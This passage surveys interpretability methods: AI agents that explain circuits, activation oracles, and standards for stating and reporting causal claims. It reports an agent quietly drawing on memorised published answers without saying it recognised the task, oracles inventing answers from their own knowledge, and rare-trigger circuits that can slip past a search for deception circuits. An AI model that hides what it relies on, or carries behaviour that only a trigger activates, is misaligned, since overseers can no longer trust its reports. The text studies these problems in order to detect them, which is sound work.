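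4. It revises its hypotheses and repeats the cycle until it states a final one.
5. Once every component has a description, Claude sorts the components into groups with similar roles, without further experiments.

The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. For head 9.9 in the IOI circuit, the agent tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the person who receives something and raises the logit of that person's name, which is close to the published role. But it also claimed the head's output encodes position rather than the identity of the name, which conflicts with its own logit lens results and Wang and colleagues' evidence that the head copies names. It added that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", though none of its experiments had tested this.

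### Scoring the agent against published work

Haklay and colleagues scored the explanations by having a second model, GPT-5, match each one to the closest published description of a group in the circuit. They also checked whether the agent's groups contained the same components as the published ones. For comparison, they gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass.

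The agent and the single pass did about equally well, coming fairly close to the published analyses but not matching them consistently. Haklay and colleagues point out that a score based on final answers gives no credit for better research, such as testing an idea on new sentences. The agent's extra experiments may also have changed few conclusions. Asking both systems to predict the model's behaviour on new sentences would help distinguish these possibilities.

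Choosing from a short list is also easier than it sounds. The last column below, calculated from the published groups, shows the score an agent would get by giving every component the most common role.

| What the model has to do | Components | Groups | Score for always giving the most common role |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| IOI, in Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | 12 | 2 | 67% |
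| Complete an acronym | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Name the colour of an object | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Say which object is in a box | 64 | 4 | 63% |

In the task about years, one group contains all the attention heads and the other all the MLP layers. An agent could put every component in the right group just by knowing its type.

### Memory and guesswork

The agent may also have seen the published explanation in its training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it correctly listed the Name Mover, S-Inhibition and Induction Heads by number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately, naming head 7.6 as an S-Inhibition Head, which it is not in the published circuit.

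This was hard to notice from the agent's work because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original terminology and still got some heads wrong. On the task about boxes, it said it didn't know the published circuit but guessed a similar algorithm from one example sentence. An agent may therefore reach a correct explanation without remembering the published one or running experiments.

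To check whether the agent used its evidence on IOI, the team mixed the experimental results with a randomly shuffled copy:

$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that the agent filled the gaps from memory or that the pattern was still visible. For example, if a head puts 90% of its attention on the right name in every sentence, that name still gets at least 27% at $\alpha = 0.7$. Some other word usually gets 63%, but that word changes from sentence to sentence, so the right name would still stand out across ten sentences.

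### When the published label is doubtful

Some disagreements may be due to errors in the published analysis. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is still a strong tendency, but the label is too simple as a general description. The test doesn't refute the label for IOI sentences, which it was originally based on and where the head may attend to the previous token more consistently.

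The evidence from the box task is more worrying because it uses the same kind of sentence as the original analysis. That analysis describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which attend to the object in the right box and copy it. In a test of 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the right object in more than half of them. One head did so in 2%. Another head's output favoured a wrong object from the prompt most strongly in 66%. An agent that described these heads accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published analysis.

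### Swapping heads with the same role

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair, the team exchanged the weights that determine where the heads attend (called KQ), and separately those that determine what they write (OV). They measured the change in the next-token probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions. The distance between the two heads is

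$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the grouping's score is the average of its heads' scores.

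Across the five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published ones scored between 0.02 and 0.21. More coherent groupings tended to agree better with the published ones on four tasks, but on IOI in Pythia-160M the two were almost unrelated.

The main limit of this test is that its score doesn't depend on the descriptions. Relabelling the Name Mover Heads as "verb movers" wouldn't change it. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also look interchangeable, whatever they do. And two heads in different layers might perform the same step but read from different directions in the residual stream, so swapping their weights would break both. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the problems of memory or doubtful labels.

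### Circuits the agent can't look up

Planted circuits avoid both of those problems. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 of the small InterpBench networks, leaving out IOI because the models might have memorized it. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, tests that role with an intervention and decides whether the result supports it. If not, the agent tries again.

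The agent had to assign each of 163 components one of five general roles, describe what the component does in this network, and say what task the whole network performs. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. On a sample, these grades agreed well with human judges' grades.

| Model running the agent | Right general role | Description score | Right overall task | Code that ran without errors |
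|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

A description score of 1 means that every description was correct, and a partly correct description earns half a point. Qwen chose the right general role two thirds of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role, but it described few components correctly. Choosing the right general role is therefore weak evidence that an agent can describe a component correctly.

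The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fit their observations. They failed more often in testing, because of incomplete test plans, code that crashed or hypotheses they never confirmed or rejected. Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, where Claude correctly explained 8 of 10 components. This result is encouraging for trained networks, but Claude may have recalled the published explanation. The planted circuits are also very small, averaging about two components each.

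### Models that describe activations in words

Most of an agent's tools return numbers or tokens, but some newer ones return sentences describing activations. Patchscopes, from 2024, inserts an activation at the question mark in a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and the model's next words serve as a description. LatentQA instead trains a model to answer questions about activations. Barez and colleagues give the example of recording the activations produced by an instruction to show "triumphant hubris", then training the describing model to answer that the assistant will sound self-assured.

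*Activation Oracles* (2025) scales this up to about a million training examples. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. It receives activations in place of some of its input, and a question in ordinary language. Training one for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on a single high-end chip.

The describer can give a fluent answer that the original model never worked out. Suppose a sentence mentions Alice, and the describer is asked which country she comes from. It may read the country from the activation, or it may recover only the name "Alice" and supply the country from its own knowledge. In the second case, it would give the same answer even if the original model had never learned where Alice was from.

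*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used three controls to test whether methods that describe a model's activations in words draw on the model's own knowledge. The simplest control gives an ordinary copy of the model the original text and no activations. On six sets of questions, such as which currency a country uses, LatentQA's method and the text-only control both averaged 64% with Llama-3.1 8B. With Ministral 8B, LatentQA's method averaged 61% and the control 68%. Patchscopes scored only 38% and 27% on the two models, even though an answer counted as right if it appeared in any of many outputs. The methods may still have used the model's own knowledge, but these questions can't show whether they did.

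Another control tests whether the activations contain enough of the input for this shortcut to work. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to turn activations back into text, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstructed text. With activations from every token, this approach answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for LatentQA's method. With one activation, it answered only 23% or 44% correctly, depending on which model reconstructed the text.

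A describer that reads more activations therefore has an easier shortcut. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the oracle reads every layer for up to 2,048 tokens. The task of predicting surrounding text from activations makes up 37.5% of its training data, and this trains the skill that the shortcut requires. A comparison with text alone is especially important for this kind of oracle.

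The most direct of Li and colleagues' controls gives the two models different knowledge. When the describer knew things that the original model did not, it made up answers from its own knowledge. Researchers can also reverse this control by giving the original model knowledge that the describer lacks. *Activation Oracles* trains oracles on one model, then applies them without further training to fine-tuned versions of that model. If fine-tuning taught the model a secret, the oracle can't already know it, so a correct answer is good evidence that the oracle read the activations, unless the prompt gives the secret away.

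An oracle may favour whichever option comes last in a question, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks its oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed. Suppose the logit difference in favour of "evaluation" is 3 when that word comes last and −2 when it comes first. Averaging the two cancels the effect of word order and leaves 0.5, so word order accounted for most of the 3.

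An oracle's stated confidence is a poor substitute for such controls. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that it is almost useless for predicting whether an answer is right. It also reports that about half of the oracles' free-text answers in a test on safety tasks were too generic to check. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree can reduce invented details, but an oracle that always answers from its own knowledge rather than from the activation will also give consistent answers. An oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words.

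So far, these tools don't seem to have made agents better investigators. Barez and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues (2026) found no clear gains from giving agents current mechanistic tools, including activation oracles. All four members of Karvonen's team had helped develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefits. The AuditBench experiments gave a similar result for some tools. A correct description may add little if an agent can learn the same thing by asking the model questions, and a wrong one can mislead the agent.

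### More controls, and more wrong stories

Agents could make explanations more reliable by running checks that people skip. Wang and colleagues left out some checks on their circuit for lack of time, but an agent could run those checks on every head, repeat them on random networks and try a hundred new sentence templates. It could also re-examine earlier work, as the doubts about the "value fetchers" show.

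However, an agent that keeps testing hypotheses until one passes will sometimes accept a wrong one, just as a researcher who considers enough wrong explanations will find one that feels right. This risk is particularly high for Khan and colleagues' agent, because the same model proposes the role, designs the test and evaluates the result. A final test on new inputs, designed by a different model without access to the earlier results, would help reduce the risk.

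The agent's instructions can also encourage false explanations. Haklay and colleagues told their agent to produce one hypothesis covering most of the prompts, and told Claude to put every component in a group. Such instructions make it hard to report that a head has no consistent role. A useful test would give an agent shuffled results or a random network and count how often it still returns a confident explanation. The noise experiment was similar, but it measured how often the agent matched the published answer, not how often it reported finding nothing.

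Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of an agent's explanations, for instance 5%. Suppose an agent explains 10,000 components and gets 2,000 wrong. The experts would read 500 explanations and find about 100 errors, which is enough to estimate the error rate to within a few percentage points. But about 1,900 wrong explanations would remain, and the experts wouldn't know which ones they were. The estimate is also accurate only if the experts can recognise wrong explanations. They would have to rerun experiments to be sure, because a language model's wrong explanations can be as well written as its right ones.

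## How should a mechanistic claim be stated and reported?

Most people who rely on a mechanistic explanation read an abstract and perhaps look at a diagram, but never examine the experiments behind it. Their confidence therefore depends largely on how the researchers word the claim and which results they report with it. Several proposals from 2026 would change both.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

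Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers who make causal claims should state their identification assumptions early in a paper, as economists expect authors to do. These are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support the causal claim. For example, if people who took a training course earn 10% more than people who did not, the course caused the difference only if the two groups would have earned the same without it. Lin and Liu say that interpretability researchers now tend to report a validation score instead, as if a good score made the assumptions unnecessary.

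| Method | Score that papers usually report | What the score leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | Whether the patch worked through a dormant or parallel route |
| Steering with an SAE feature | Change in behaviour | Whether the feature is a basic unit of the model or one of many ways to divide up its activations |
| Distributed alignment search | Interchange-intervention accuracy | Whether the search found a variable or constructed one |
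| Probing followed by ablation | Fall in performance | Whether the ablation removed all the relevant information |

One person coded ten well-known papers, including the IOI study, to check how common this is. None had a section listing its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. The coder judged that none made a real attempt to refute its main claim, though three made a partial attempt. The coder also judged that five papers used a validation score in place of the assumptions and that three partly did. The other two were written to criticise such scores.

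Lin and Liu chose these ten papers deliberately, so the counts can't show how common the problem is across the field. They then had two people code 30 papers and concluded that between 19 and 26 substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how disagreements were settled. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, when chance alone would have produced about 42%.

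The coders of the 30 papers read only titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu treat the absence of any dedicated section in all 30 as their most robust finding, but abstracts don't show whether the body of a paper has such a section, so the coders would probably have found none even if many papers had one. Lin and Liu are also unfair to the IOI study when they write that it never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, devised a test for missing routes and reported that their circuit did not fully pass it.

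Their argument doesn't depend on the counts, though. A circuit's faithfulness score is a measurement, and it takes further assumptions to conclude that the circuit is how the model does the task. Lin and Liu propose five rules.

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If it makes a causal claim, name the strategy for getting from the data to the cause.
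3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what remains of the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

The fourth rule is probably the most useful, because it makes authors think of a rival explanation. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". In its training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. A neuron that causes the masculine translation could be responding to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Sentences like those in the training data can't distinguish these explanations. An author following the fourth rule would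 have to name a sentence that could, such as one about a man with a different job.

### Which results to report

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every method on five dimensions and reporting all of them, including the unfavourable ones.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the two |
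| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Ablating them, isolating them, and testing other behaviours |
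| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in accuracy when people use it to predict the model's behaviour |

The IOI results show why reporting only one dimension isn't enough. The whole circuit's sufficiency is 0.87 as a share of the model's performance, which on its own suggests a nearly complete explanation. Yet the Name Mover Heads, which are supposed to carry out the circuit's last step, have a necessity of only 0.05 because other heads take over their role when they are removed.

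Some of the proposed measures need care. Let $s(B)$ be the average effect of an intervention on behaviour $B$. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(B')|}$$

If ablating a head changes the target score by 2 and each of 5 control scores by 0.1, the head's specificity is 2/2.5, or 80%. With 60 such controls, the same head's specificity is 2/8, or 25%. Specificity scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies use the same controls.

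The measure of human interpretability is the most relevant to false insight. It is the probability that people predict the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation minus the probability that they do so without it. An explanation that feels clear but doesn't improve predictions scores zero. But studies with people are slow and expensive, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that pass marks on any of the five dimensions may be arbitrary.

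Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability research for AI safety. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit. How much should this reassure anyone? Suppose there was a 20% chance that the model had such a circuit, that it could be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it. The chance that it exists after the search is

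$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8} \approx 15\%$$

The search has lowered the probability from 20% to 15%, but "we found no deception circuit" sounds like much more.

Barez and colleagues recommend stating the coverage in the claim itself, for instance that no deception circuit was found among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores. This is much better than leaving the coverage out, but a percentage of edges isn't a percentage of the computation, which nobody knows how to measure. The claim should also name the prompts, because attribution scores depend on them. A circuit that activates only after a rare trigger could score low on ordinary prompts and fall outside the top 10%.

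### Auditing claims after publication

Even a carefully worded claim can become outdated. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and corrections too small for a paper. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and revise them as methods change.

The platform would also record which results each claim depends on. After Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicts where editing works, such a record could have flagged every claim that relied on successful edits as evidence for tracing. Lan and colleagues have not yet built the platform or recruited its users, so nobody knows whether researchers would maintain these records.

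They have built a small auditing tool for claims to have found a minimal circuit. A language model reads an explanation and checks it against ten items. One is whether the explanation claims a minimal circuit at all. The others cover whether it gives evidence that the circuit

- is sufficient, necessary and small;
- works on held-out data and wasn't chosen from favourable examples;
- passes causal interventions and null controls;
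- stays the same across random seeds and different ways of breaking ties.

The tool marked eight items as satisfied for a toy explanation of an IOI circuit. The explanation failed the last two items, which covered seeds and ties.

Ties matter because many searches use greedy pruning, which repeatedly removes the part whose removal does the least harm. In the earlier network, where either $A$ or $B$ is enough to produce the output, a greedy search removes one, and the other then becomes essential. The resulting small circuit is sufficient and passes a necessity test within the circuit, but it omits half of the mechanism. Breaking the tie the other way would reveal the omission.

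The tool is seriously limited because it reads the explanation without rerunning the experiments. It could approve a sentence reporting a null control even if the control was badly designed. For high-stakes uses, Lan and colleagues describe a fuller audit in which people reproduce the results. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to use a model that flags descriptions of possible heart attacks. The study's data, baselines and reproduced plots all look sound, but the study measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent".

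This can mislead. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 20%, "non-urgent" 40% and all other words 40%. After a patch, the probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but "non-urgent" is still twice as likely, so the logit difference between them hasn't changed. The patch made the model more likely to give one of the two labels without affecting its choice between them. The auditors in the example find this by recomputing the results with logit differences, and ask for a new study with the metric fixed in advance.

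### Setting pass marks in advance

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the standard for success before seeing the results. This stops a researcher from trying several tests and reporting only the one that a wrong explanation happened to pass, though it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds for explaining a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters. The network takes strings of brackets as input and outputs each bracket's type, the nesting depth and whether the string is valid so far.

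| Comparison | Pass mark | Result | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output probabilities and the proposed algorithm's | Average divergence below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Yes |
| The network's weights and the specification's | Mean squared difference below 0.001 | 0 | No |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 | No |
| Predicted and measured losses after ablation | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 | No |

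The first result missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reports it as a miss instead of relaxing the threshold. To show how a seriously wrong explanation would score, McCann also damaged the part of the network that reports depth. This made the divergence 977 times larger, so the original miss is small by comparison.

The other three passes provide no evidence about the mechanism, as McCann acknowledges. The specification was the trained network itself with labels added, so its weights had to match. McCann originally planned to predict the effects of patching from gradients, but across five networks the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann then kept the threshold at 0.99 but switched to integrated gradients. For a single component, these equal the effect of ablating it, apart from small numerical errors, so the test could no longer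 fail.

A preset threshold therefore means little unless the measurement is also fixed in advance. The plan also changed in other ways. McCann calls a change to the training penalty the only deviation from the plan, but the paper also describes replacing the planned specification and using a tenth of the planned samples. Readers can judge these changes only because McCann discloses them.

### How common are these practices?

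Good figures for the whole field are hard to find. Barez and colleagues list selective examples, missing baselines and under-reported reproducibility as problems, but don't say how often each occurs. Lin and Liu come closest to giving a rate: in a hand-picked sample of ten papers, they found that only three made even a partial attempt at refutation.

Preregistration seems to be rare, though two examples are too few to tell how rare. Mahale preregistered a grid of IOI analyses and McCann preregistered thresholds, both in single-author work from 2026.

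Independent checks are easier to find, at least for famous results. Other teams have rescored the IOI circuit, tested the link between tracing and editing, and reanalysed networks that combine permutations. The group Second Look Research now aims to replicate work in interpretability and AI safety. But Lan and colleagues point out that checking someone else's paper takes time and brings little prestige, so many useful checks never become papers. For example, one researcher retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. The researcher reported this in a comment on a forum post and was unsure how to interpret it.

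### One claim in three versions

Summarising the IOI study as "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with a circuit of 26 attention heads" suggests three things that the evidence doesn't support: that the model recognises a grammatical category, that it does so in any sentence, and that these heads are the whole mechanism.

If the only evidence were the circuit's faithfulness score, the claim should be close to a description of the measurement:

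> On two-name sentences from 15 templates, 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small reproduce 87% of the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when we set the other heads to their average activations.

The sentence should include the ablation method because Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable methods give quite different scores. This version doesn't include a description of what any head does.

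The tests on the Name Mover Heads allow a claim about a mechanism, but for three heads instead of 26:

> On two-name sentences from 15 templates, three attention heads in GPT-2 small help produce the right name by attending to it and copying it into the output.

Wang and colleagues tested what these heads attend to and what they write, and the results support this version. The claim would be wrong if making the heads attend to a different name did not raise that name's logit.

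Two further results limit the claim. Other heads take over when these three are removed, and the model usually still prefers the right name when both names occur twice, which the proposed procedure can't explain. A version that takes account of both would be:

> On two-name sentences from 15 templates, three attention heads in GPT-2 small normally help produce the right name by copying it into the output. Other heads can largely replace these three, and how the model selects the name is only partly understood.

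This is longer and less quotable than the original, but an experiment supports each part of it.

### Objections

Some researchers worry that rules like these would discourage exploration. People often find a mechanism by looking at activations without a hypothesis, and Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from starting out informally. Preregistration allows this because it applies to how an idea is tested, not how it was found. McCann's main hypothesis, for example, came after the first network's results unexpectedly failed to predict the effects of ablation in four others, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69. McCann then proposed that separately trained networks do the same computation in coordinates rotated relative to each other, and tested this on nine larger models.

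Lin and Liu also give exploratory papers the option of making only descriptive claims. This could become a loophole, because eight of the ten abstracts in their audit made causal claims only implicitly. Authors could delete a few words and leave readers with the same impression.

A checklist can also create false confidence. Lin and Liu expect that some authors would fill the required section with boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn against treating their guidelines as proof of quality. Totals are especially misleading. "Three of four thresholds passed" would be a true summary of McCann's results for the first network, even though none of the three could have failed. The toy IOI explanation satisfied eight of ten items, but the two it failed concern whether another search would have found a different minimal circuit. It would help to report, next to each item, what result would have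 counted as a failure.

The objection about cost is harder to answer. Barez and colleagues admit that evaluating all five dimensions may be too expensive for large studies. Training one kind of transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of GPU-hours, and they warn that heavy spending on interpretability could delay other safeguards. Researchers who favour the pragmatic approach might add that whether a method succeeds on a real task matters more than a complete set of scores.

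How much checking is worthwhile depends on how people will use the explanation. If an SAE feature only points an investigator to some suspicious documents, a wrong label wastes an hour or two, because the investigator will read the documents anyway. A hospital that relied on a circuit to decide which patients are urgent would be much less likely to catch a mistake. Even when more demanding tests aren't justified, researchers can still state which inputs they used, how much of the model they examined and which attempts failed, which requires no extra experiments.
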